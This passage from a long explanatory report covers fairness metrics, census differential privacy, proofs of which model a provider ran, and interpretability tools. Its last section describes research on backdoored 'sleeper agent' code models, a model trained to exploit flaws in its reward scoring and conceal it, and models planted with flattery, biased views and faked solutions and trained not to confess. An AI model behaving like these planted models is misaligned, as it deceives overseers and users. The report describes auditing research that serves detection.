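Courts and banks do not need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that approximate fairness does not entirely remove the conflict: as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either the groups' base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection. But allowing moderate gaps can be much less restrictive. With a white PPV of 59.1%, as in Chouldechova's data, the formula implies that COMPAS could have had equal error rates of both kinds if its PPV for Black defendants had been about 70%. That is a gap of 11 points, compared with 30 points in the worked example, where the base rates are much further apart. The theorems therefore matter less where groups have similar base rates, and an auditor should calculate the size of the conflict before treating it as an obstacle.

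It is also possible to leave the score alone and change what people do with it. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating brings a longer penalty, the average difference in penalty between non-reoffenders in two groups is

(longest penalty − shortest penalty) × (difference in false positive rates)

If a flag adds ten months in custody, false positive rates of 20% and 5% produce an average difference of a month and a half. If it only triggers a court date reminder, the same gap does very little harm. Some American courts use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and then a false positive may even benefit the person. That the harm depends on how the score is used is probably the most useful of the replies, although a company that sells a score rarely controls how a judge uses it.

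The remaining reply is that the recorded base rates may be wrong. Researchers observe arrests rather than reoffending, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The records will show base rates of 30% and 20%, and every metric that uses the recorded outcome will carry the same error. Someone who was rated high-risk and reoffended without getting caught will count as a false positive. The data can also contain ordinary mistakes. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year datasets that ProPublica had built and many later studies reused. The theorems still hold, because they apply to whatever base rates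 are used, but a conflict between fairness metrics in the recorded data may partly reflect how the police work.

### Methods for reducing bias

Developers can intervene in the training data, during training, or after it.

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. In the worked example, 700 of the 2,000 people reoffended, or 35%. A developer can make both groups appear to have that rate by weighting reoffenders at 0.7 in the first group and 1.75 in the second, and non-reoffenders at 1.3 and about 0.81. If the difference in recorded rates comes from policing, reweighting may correct it. If the difference is real, the reweighted data misrepresents both groups, and the model's scores will tend to be too low for the first and too high for the second. Balanced data also does not guarantee balanced decisions. When Amsterdam reweighted the data for a welfare model, bias appeared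 in a different direction.

In constrained training, the developer adds a penalty to the error *L* that the model is learning to reduce:

*L* + *λ* × (gap in false positive rates)

*λ* is another parameter that someone must choose, and the larger it is, the more accuracy training can give up to close the gap. This method directly targets the metric someone cares about, but it may close the gap by making the model perform worse for the group it served better, and a gap closed on training data can reopen on new cases.

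The simplest method is to keep the model and set a separate cut-off for each group. Chouldechova thinks giving up equal predictive values in this way may sometimes be the best option. Moving a group's cut-off lowers either its false positive rate or its false negative rate and raises the other, so this method can usually equalise only one of the two rates across groups. It also means treating two people with identical scores differently because of their group, which is close to what the Finnish tribunal objected to in the loan case. US employment law forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on hiring tests for different races or sexes.

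Language models complicate all three methods. When a company has a chatbot rate job applicants from 1 to 10, the theorems apply to the ratings as they would to any other scores. But most of what a chatbot produces is advice, summaries or conversation. These outputs don't flag anyone, and no later event shows whether they were correct, so there is no false positive rate to equalise.

Testers therefore tend to compare pairs of requests that differ only in a name, a gender or a dialect. No verifier can yet prove a claim about all such pairs for a network as large as a chatbot's, so testers have to sample. They also have to decide which differences in the answers count as bias. For example, a man and a woman should get different answers about cancer screening but the same answer about what salary to request.

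Remedies for bias also differ for chatbots. Text collected from the internet seldom records its author's group, which makes reweighting difficult, and open-ended text has no cut-off to move. Developers mostly rely on further training with examples of preferred answers, or on written instructions to the model. Either method can make a chatbot avoid stereotypes in conversation, but it may still be unfair when a customer uses it to rank job applications, a task the developer may never have tested it on.

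### What someone has to choose

Every fairness audit depends on four chosen parameters: the groups, the metric, the tolerance and the price of each kind of error.

An audit can detect bias only between the groups it compares. The Broward County data contain six racial groups, but Chouldechova, like most people who discuss the case, compared two. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same dataset to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, and reported evidence of disparate impact on the Hispanic group. A tool can also pass separate tests for race and sex but still be unfair to older Black women. Checking every combination of traits soon produces groups too small for reliable statistics, so auditors have to limit which combinations they check.

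The best-known tolerance is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The 80% figure is a rule of thumb, and its effect depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a fraud detector flags 4% of one group and 2% of another. It clears 96% and 98%, a ratio of 0.98, which passes. If the auditor compares the shares flagged instead, the ratio is 0.5, which would fail. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish ratios of this kind but sets no minimum ratio.

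The price of errors determines where the cut-off should be. Suppose a missed reoffender is *k* times as costly as a wrongly flagged person. For someone with a calibrated risk *s*, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *s*), while not flagging has an expected cost of *k* × *s*. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever

*s* > 1/(1 + *k*)

Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6 the court should flag anyone with a risk above 28%, and at 15 anyone above about 6%. A very large number of defendants fall between those two thresholds, and whether the court should flag them depends entirely on a judgement about how bad it is to detain someone who would have done nothing.

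### Epsilon and the 2020 census

Differential privacy, the noise-adding technique, reduces the choice to a single number, the privacy budget *ε*. Let *M* be the noisy procedure that turns records into published results, and let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one person's record. The procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*,

P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*)

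With *ε* = 1, including one person's record can make any result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. If an attacker knows every other record and thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person is in the data, the results can move that estimate no higher than 73% and no lower than 27%. An initial estimate of 10% can rise to at most 23%.

A survey about drug use shows how noise achieves this. Each respondent secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails flips again to choose "yes" or "no" at random. Drug users answer "yes" 75% of the time and non-users 25%, a ratio of 3, which corresponds to an *ε* of about 1.1. No single answer proves that a respondent uses drugs, but the researcher can still estimate the total. The protection weakens quickly as *ε* grows. In the blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, Ted calculates that at *ε* = 5 an attacker's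 suspicion can rise from 10% to 94%. A slide presentation by NIST, the US standards institute, lists setting *ε* as the first hazard of the technique and gives a traditional rule of thumb of 1 or less.

A census cannot easily follow that rule, because the privacy losses from separate tables add up. For a single count, noise with an average size of 1/*ε* is enough, so *ε* = 1 gives an average error of about one person. If that *ε* were split evenly across 1,000 counts of the same people, each count would get 0.001 and have an average error of about 1,000 people.

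The US Census Bureau repeatedly raised its privacy-loss budget as it prepared the 2020 data. National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) records a value of 0.25 in an early trial, which left the data useful only for testing the software, and values of 4 for people and 2 for housing in an October 2019 demonstration. By April 2021 the total was 12.2. That June, the Census Bureau (2021) announced that its Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee had chosen 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. The committee was responding to users who wanted more accurate figures for small towns, tribal areas and racial groups. It refused a request for nearly perfect accuracy at the level of the city block, reasoning that this would defeat the system.

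Under the simple definition above, an *ε* of 12.2 permits a factor of about 200,000, and 19.61 permits about 330 million. These are worst-case limits for someone who combines all the published tables, and the real protection may be much better. The National Academies' report concludes only that the real protection "is harder to know" at such high values.

AP's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* quotes the demographer Steven Ruggles, who had found earlier versions of the method too inaccurate and now thought the *ε* was too high to provide much privacy. Alabama sued to stop the Census Bureau from using the method on redistricting data. Thomas Saenz, head of a Mexican American civil rights organisation, worried that small shifts in the data could decide whether a minority group formed the majority in a district.

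The evidence on redistricting is mixed. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, tested the April 2021 version of the system on 2010 data. An average voting precinct's population changed by only 18 people, or about 1%, but the system tended to make mixed areas look more uniform than they were, which sometimes changed the number of districts where a minority group formed the majority. They traced much of the bias to the later step that removes negative counts and makes the totals agree, rather than to the noise itself. Duchin, Matthews and Suwal (2022), in *Census TopDown*, examined reconstructed Texas data and found no threat to drawing balanced districts or detecting racially polarised voting. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, analysed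 millions of computer-generated maps. They found that sharp legal thresholds could amplify the noise, but that Alabama's complaint lacked support, at least for state legislatures. The risk seems greatest for small districts such as school boards, where a few dozen people matter more.

In June 2026 the US government abandoned the method. The Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans adding noise to any new statistical product of the Census Bureau. The bureau must instead publish coarser figures, for example by rounding or grouping, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) welcomes the change but accepts that it can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure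 Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both.

Under the ban, officials still have to decide how coarsely to round and how small a group they may report on, but they no longer have a single number that limits the total loss of privacy.

### Who should choose

Legislators have the best claim to set a parameter that decides whose interests give way. Saenz argued that Congress, not just the bureau, should decide whether privacy in the census outranks the enforcement of voting rights. But statutes seldom contain numbers. American law requires the bureau to keep answers confidential but doesn't specify an *ε*, and Congress could hardly have revised one between April and June 2021 in response to test results.

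Regulators and agencies can revise numbers and consult people about them, but how well they do so varies. The bureau published several rounds of demonstration data before it set its 2020 value. The 2026 order took effect immediately and without public comment, which Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticizes. Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* describes the order as partly a policy choice about acceptable risk. The 2021 decision was also partly a policy choice, although a technical committee made it.

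The people affected know best how much an error harms them, but they do not all want the same thing. Defendants and crime victims, for example, will weigh a false positive differently. Who takes part also matters. The requests that the bureau listed in 2021 came from people who use census data, and nearly all were for greater accuracy, while the millions of people whose answers were at stake had no comparable lobby.

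Developers understand their systems and cannot release one without setting a cut-off, so they end up choosing the fairness criterion whenever nobody else has. They also have an interest in choosing one that their system meets. Northpointe may have sincerely believed that equal predictive value was the right test, but its system, COMPAS, also passed that test.

A sensible division of responsibility would have legislators name the protected groups and say which errors matter most, and regulators turn those priorities into numbers after public consultation. Developers would report how their systems perform on every common metric, including the ones they fail. Reporting would take little extra work once they have the outcomes. If a company publishes the four counts for each group, anyone can calculate all the metrics in the table above except calibration, which needs the counts for each score.

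## Proving which model was run, and what the proof costs

Published error rates help customers only if the company measured the same model that it runs for them. The customer of a hosted chatbot sees only an answer and a bill, so a provider could swap in a weaker model unnoticed. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) warns that a provider could also run the advertised model at lower numerical precision or return a stored answer. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds the risk of overbilling, since some providers charge for reasoning text that they never show the customer.

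Outsiders can look for a swapped model by comparing many answers statistically, but that gives them little certainty about any single answer. Cryptographic proofs and protected chips can provide that certainty about a single answer. In most published measurements, a full proof takes at least hundreds of times as long as the computation itself. Protected chips slow a model down far less, but the customer has to trust the company that made them.

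### Checking a product without redoing it

A customer who wanted to rerun the model would need the company's weights and a great deal of hardware. But checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised such a check for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network.

Let *A* be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A company claims that their product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Instead of multiplying *A* by *B*, the checker picks a vector *r*, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. For *r* = (1, 1):

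*B* × *r* = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)

*A* × (11, 15) = (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93)

*C* × *r* = (19 + 22, 43 + 50) = (41, 93)

The last two lines agree. If the company had written 51 instead of 50, the last line would have been (41, 94), and the checker would have known that *C* was wrong.

A company that knew *r* in advance could pass this check with a wrong product. It could raise the 50 to 51 and lower the 43 to 42, and the second row would still add up to 93. The checker therefore chooses *r* at random after receiving *C*. If a coin toss sets each entry of *r* to 0 or 1, a wrong product passes one test at most half the time and passes twenty independent tests less than once in a million attempts.

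The test isn't worth running on matrices this small, because it takes 12 multiplications to check a product that took 8. But the language model Llama-2-7B has a width of 4,096, and for two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the usual method takes 69 billion multiplications while one test takes 50 million, about 1,400 times fewer.

Freivalds' test is not enough to verify a chatbot, because the checker needs to know the matrices, which include the weights that companies keep secret. The test also checks only matrix products, and a network applies other functions, such as ReLU, between them.

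### From one product to a whole model

A commitment deals with the secrecy by fixing a large set of numbers without revealing them. In one common design, the company's software computes a hash of each number, a short fingerprint that no other data will match in practice. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains, which the company publishes. The company can later "open" any number by revealing it together with the fingerprints that connect it to the published one, about twenty for a set of a million. If the company changed a single weight, the published fingerprint would no longer match.

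The sumcheck protocol deals with the matrix products. The entry 50 in the example above is the sum 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. Draw one straight line through 3 and 4, and another through 6 and 8:

*a*(*t*) = 3 + *t*

*b*(*t*) = 6 + 2*t*

Their product is *g*(*t*) = 18 + 12*t* + 2*t*², which equals 18 at *t* = 0 and 32 at *t* = 1. The company sends the checker this formula. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 50, picks a random value such as *t* = 5, and checks that *g*(5) equals *a*(5) × *b*(5). Here both are 128. A company that claimed the entry was 51 would have to send a different formula, such as 18 + 13*t* + 2*t*², which gives 133 at *t* = 5 and fails the check. Two different formulas of this type agree at no more than two values of *t*, and real systems pick *t* from such a large range that a false formula has practically no chance of passing.

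A sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds of this, because each round halves the number of terms. At the end the checker needs only one value from each table of numbers, and the company supplies it by opening a commitment. (This calls for a more elaborate type of commitment, since a value like *a*(5) lies on the line but not in the original table.)

Lookup arguments are used for functions such as exponentials, which take many additions and multiplications to build. Both sides agree on a table of correct input and output pairs, and the company proves that every pair it used is in the table. Wang's tables have 65,536 rows, and the rounding they introduce had almost no measurable effect on how well the models predicted text.

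To make the proof zero-knowledge, the company adds random masking so that the opened values reveal nothing about the weights. It can also replace the checker's random choices with a hash of everything sent so far, because it cannot control the hash's output. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check, even years later.

### Why proving is slow

These checks rely on exact equality, so rounding would break them. Proof systems therefore calculate in a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours on a clock do at twelve. AI chips are designed for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. If a processor handles these in 32-bit pieces, multiplying two of them takes 64 smaller multiplications. The circuits that make AI chips fast at running models have mostly gone unused during proving.

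The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte card only because the software processes one layer at a time. When they tried a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), the step needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has.

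The best-known speed figure is for zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, which took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues ran a reworked version of the software on a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof took 34 seconds for 1,024 tokens and 48 seconds for 2,048, which was 341 and 249 times as long as the plain computation. They extrapolate to about 25 minutes for all 32 layers, longer than the original figure for the larger model. Such figures evidently depend heavily on the machine and the version of the software.

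Newer systems prove a whole generated reply at once instead of starting again for each token. Xia and colleagues collected the developers' own figures for several systems but warn against using them to rank the systems, because the hardware, text lengths and security levels differ.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | One A100 graphics processor |
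| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.68 s | Ordinary server |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 0.34–0.47 s | Ordinary server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.69–0.94 s | Ordinary server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 s | One H100 graphics processor |

The last row is the newest and by far the fastest. Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026, reports 53 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. If that speed holds up, proofs could accompany live chat. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis of the launch, the system handles at most 16,000 tokens and rounds the numbers in matrix products to 8 bits, and the company has not published how long a complete proof takes. The company also has not named its proof system or released anything that others could run. The product is meant to replace trust, but outsiders cannot examine whether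 a false proof would pass.

Proofs of training are further from practical use. Xia and colleagues found that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model took 38 to 253 seconds, depending on the length of the text. That is 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. At 253 seconds per step, proving a thousand steps would take about 70 hours.

Their tests also showed that, in the reworked zkLLM code, the proof still verified after someone changed the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. This flaw matters more than speed, since catching changed weights is the main reason to have such a proof. The mathematics of zkLLM may be sound, but the customer relies on the program, so someone independent has to check it, as with the formal verifiers described earlier.

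### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

Much of the cost comes from proving every step. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) instead check a few steps at random. The server commits to every value its network computed to produce an answer. The customer's software picks one unit in the last layer, requests its value and the values that fed into it, and redoes that calculation with the agreed model's weights. It then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check one layer back, continuing until it reaches the customer's question.

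Checking isolated units would often miss a swapped model, because similar models compute nearly the same values in their early layers. When Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, the measured difference rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. A path from the output back to the input always passes through the late layers, where the models differ most.

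With the lightweight method, the server needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run of Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds on the same machine to prove one. The lightweight proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, but takes 12 milliseconds to check instead of 2.4 seconds.

In exchange, the method gives a weaker guarantee. It can expose a server that ran a substantially different model, which is probably what most customers worry about, but it could easily miss one that altered a handful of values. Its security also rests on experiments. The researchers tried to forge the internal values of Llama-2-7B and failed in all of the roughly 3.5 million path checks, but somebody may yet find a better attack. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

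Guo and colleagues keep the thorough check but apply it to very few requests. They reason that a provider saves money only by cheating often, so an auditor can catch it with a small random sample. In their system, IMMACULATE, the provider commits to about a kilobyte of data per token for every request. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after receiving the answer.

The proof cannot require an exact match, because an honest provider's graphics processors round slightly differently from run to run. IMMACULATE instead measures the distance at each step between the probabilities the provider used and those of the full-precision model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the distance exceeded 0.1 in 0.017% of steps when the provider was honest, 1.7% when it secretly used 8-bit numbers, and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. The auditor flags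 an answer with too many large distances. This test caught at least 40% of the answers from substituted models but as few as 1.3% of those computed with 8-bit numbers.

Even a low detection rate is enough if the auditor asks often. Suppose that the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check recognises 1% of the bad answers. To have a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once, the auditor needs

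log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests

The provider loses at most about 1% of its capacity. But the result depends heavily on the 10%, which is a chosen parameter. If a provider cheated on 1% of requests, the auditor would need about 30,000 audits. The calculation also assumes that the provider cannot recognise the auditor, which may be hard to guarantee if the auditor sends thousands of test questions from a few accounts.

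The paper describes IMMACULATE as working "without trusted hardware", but its prototype runs the check in a protected part of an Intel processor instead of using zero-knowledge proofs. The check runs 400 to 900 times more slowly there than the model runs on a graphics processor. Anyone who wanted to avoid trusting Intel would need zero-knowledge proofs, which take more computation, but only for the sampled requests.

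All these methods show that the provider ran the model that matches a particular fingerprint, but not that the model is good. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a company commits to a model with the advertised design and number of parameters but picks weights that make most of the computation trivial. The company can then run a much smaller model, and the proof still verifies. To rule this out, someone has to test the committed model.

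*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit a model without seeing its weights. The auditor first announces what to measure and which range of results is acceptable. The developer then commits to the finished model. The auditor reveals the test questions only after that, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer runs the model on the questions and proves the resulting score. For the operations the researchers measured, on a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second.

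The proof covers only the finished model, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the length of training, but it also cannot show that the developer kept a promise to leave out certain data. The score can measure harmful answers or the gap in performance between two groups, so a developer could prove that a secret model meets a fairness metric chosen by the auditor.

### Protected chips

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, relies on hardware instead of finite-field arithmetic. The chip encrypts a region of memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter what runs there. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it. On request, the chip signs those hashes with a secret key that nobody can extract. A remote customer compares the hashes with those of the expected software and checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

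This requires much less computation than a proof. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100. Companies already sell such services. noze describes Google's Private AI Compute, which runs models on protected versions of Google's own AI chips and releases credentials to a machine only after checking its hashes. Phala's *Google* (2026), a product page, offers Google's open model Gemma 4 31B on a protected graphics processor, with signed receipts, for $0.46 per million output tokens.

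An enclave shows which software ran, but customers also want to know whether that software has passed any tests. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge that connects the two. (It has nothing to do with the start-up's proofs described above.) It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on test code and test questions. If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer can load it into a separate one that compresses it and signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.
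2. A fresh enclave starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key, and signs the key together with the hash of the image. The developer and the auditor check the signature and use the key to send in the model and the tests. Neither can see what the other has sent.
3. The enclave runs the tests and produces a single result. It signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to this result, and publishes the statement in a public log.
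4. When a customer uses the service, another enclave fetches the statement, loads the model, and stops if the hash does not match. It sends each answer with a signature that covers the model's hash, the question, the answer and the test result.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no graphics processor. It generated 1.84 tokens per second with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. At the listed rental prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, or about 48 times as much in the enclave. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor without an enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected graphics processors to cost as little as five times normal use.

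The design lets a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of a compressed version, so customers may be using a model that nobody has tested directly. The audit's results may not fully apply to the deployed model, because compression changes performance. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51% of questions correctly and the full model answered 59%.

Customers must also trust Amazon, which designed the enclaves and operates the data centres that house them. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on protected hardware, including one that tampers with how a computer addresses its memory. NVIDIA's documentation for the H100, according to noze, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the chip protects against. This exclusion matters because the provider the customer distrusts often has physical possession of the chip. Running the same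 audit on chips from several manufacturers would let people rely on whichever they trusted, but breaking any one of the chips could then expose the model to thieves.

### A correct computation of an unfair score

Full proofs are already practical for many of the small models that make decisions about people. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested a logistic regression, a simple formula that lenders have long used for credit scores. Proving one result took about 0.6 seconds and checking the proof took 0.14. The calculation alone takes five millionths of a second, so proving it took more than 100,000 times as long, but few people would object to waiting another half a second for a loan decision. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for cases like this, where an auditor may want to examine a single decision months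 later without trusting anyone's hardware.

These proofs would make it much harder for a lender to show inspectors a fair model and use a biased one on its customers. If each decision came with a proof tied to the fingerprint of the inspected model, customers could detect the switch. Proofs for only some decisions are less useful. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a proof covers the model the company committed to, not the service it is running. A lender could prove the decisions an auditor asked about and make the rest some other way.

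A valid proof attached to the Finnish lender's refusal would have confirmed only that the arithmetic was correct, and the tribunal did not object to the arithmetic. Such a proof also does not check the facts that go into a score, so it would still be valid if the refusal were based on somebody else's payment record.

Proofs for larger models have the same limit. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, a proof will show only that the advertised model recommended it. Every proof would also still be valid if a hospital bought that model to summarise letters and then used it to decide which patients to see first.

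## Experiments on tools that read a model's internals

A proof that a company ran the advertised model does not explain why the model answered as it did. An auditor with white-box access can record activations, the numbers a network calculates between question and answer, and try to work out what they represent. Researchers call this field mechanistic interpretability. Its tools have helped investigators find behaviours that someone had planted in a model. But in a 2026 test on behaviour that nobody had planted, three of these tools added nothing to what a reader could learn from the conversation.

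### What the tools produce

A linear probe is a formula that scores activations for one property. Suppose a layer has only two units (real layers have thousands). Their activations average (3, 1) on texts about something dangerous and (1, 2) on other texts. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the direction (2, −1). To score a new text, the probe multiplies the two activations by 2 and −1 and adds the results. Activations of (4, 1) score 8 − 1 = 7, and activations of (1, 3) score 2 − 3 = −1. A high score suggests that the text is about something dangerous, but someone has to choose the cut-off.

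Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, describe a striking success. Researchers had trained a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, some of the same researchers built a probe from pairs of prompts as simple as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe told the two modes apart with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5.)

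A probe finds only what its builder thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts without being given a list of them. Inspecting single units is not enough, because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a long list it has learned. If the list contains (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), it can rewrite (3, 5) as 3 × (1, 1) + 2 × (0, 1). The user sees the strengths of these two features, 3 and 2, and a label for each, such as "AI regulation", usually written by a language model. But (3, 5) also equals 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1). Training typically penalises large strengths, which favours the first version, but this preference comes from the tool and may not reflect how the model works.

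Circuit tracing links features across layers into a diagram of how the model arrived at one word. In an example from the survey, a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a bomb. The diagram shows a feature for "explosives" feeding one for "potassium nitrate", which affects the next word. If the first feature has strength 2 and each unit of it adds 1.5 to the second, the arrow between them gets a weight of 3. The diagram often describes a more readable stand-in for parts of the model. Training the stand-in can take thousands of GPU hours for a model with 9 billion parameters.

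The newest tools are language models trained to put activations into words. An activation oracle answers questions about them, while a natural-language autoencoder writes a free description. In one training example for a tool of this kind, the activation came from a prompt requesting "a brief sense of triumphant hubris". When asked about the assistant's style, the tool was trained to answer that it would convey self-assured victory. The output is easy to read, but the tool may reconstruct the prompt from the activation and guess the rest. Barez and colleagues report that this failure is severe and common.

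### Correlation and causal tests

A probe might recover an applicant's gender from a hiring model's activations even if the model never uses it. To find out whether the model uses gender, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

One method deletes the probe's direction. With activations *h* and direction *w*, the edited activations are

*h* − (*h* · *w* / |*w*|²) × *w*

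For *h* = (4, 1) and *w* = (2, −1), *h* · *w* is 7 and |*w*|² is 5, so the result is (4, 1) − 1.4 × (2, −1) = (1.2, 2.4). The probe's score for this is zero. The researcher then runs the remaining layers. If the hiring recommendation changes, the deleted information probably contributed to the original one, but the model may have used another copy of the information even if the recommendation stays the same.

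In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from the model's run on a woman's application into its run on a man's, then checks whether the recommendation for the man moves towards the one the woman received.

Even a causal test can fail to single out the mechanism researchers have in mind. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe a study in which patching what looked like the right direction changed the output as expected, but so did activating a second direction at right angles to it.

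### Games with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training and to hide that it did so. Three of the four teams discovered this. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with ordinary prompting and searches of the training data, so the game doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. Because only one team lacked the weights and training data, the game is also weak evidence about how much that access matters.

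In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such games on a much larger scale by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming tasks. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

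With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which did not read the model's internals, it succeeded in 58%. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings and had the target continue them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to withhold information. Two similar tools reached 53% and 52%.

The tools that used activations did worse. On models whose faults were planted with documents and which had the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47%. They made little difference on models whose faults were planted with conversations. Against the stronger training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with them than with chat alone. One tool that pushed activations toward "honesty" cut the overall success rate to 22%, because the models' outputs then described faults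 they did not have and the agent pursued them.

Some individual cases were more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user raised specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The figure was 15 with two tools that needed no internal access. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder gave a useful clue, a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue.

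### Behaviour that nobody planted

Auditors of real systems rarely look for something that was planted as a test. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested three of these tools on oddities that arose naturally. The result was negative, and it is more convincing because Karvonen had led the development of one of the three tools, activation oracles.

In one experiment, a target model responded to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to see which edits made the behaviour more or less common.

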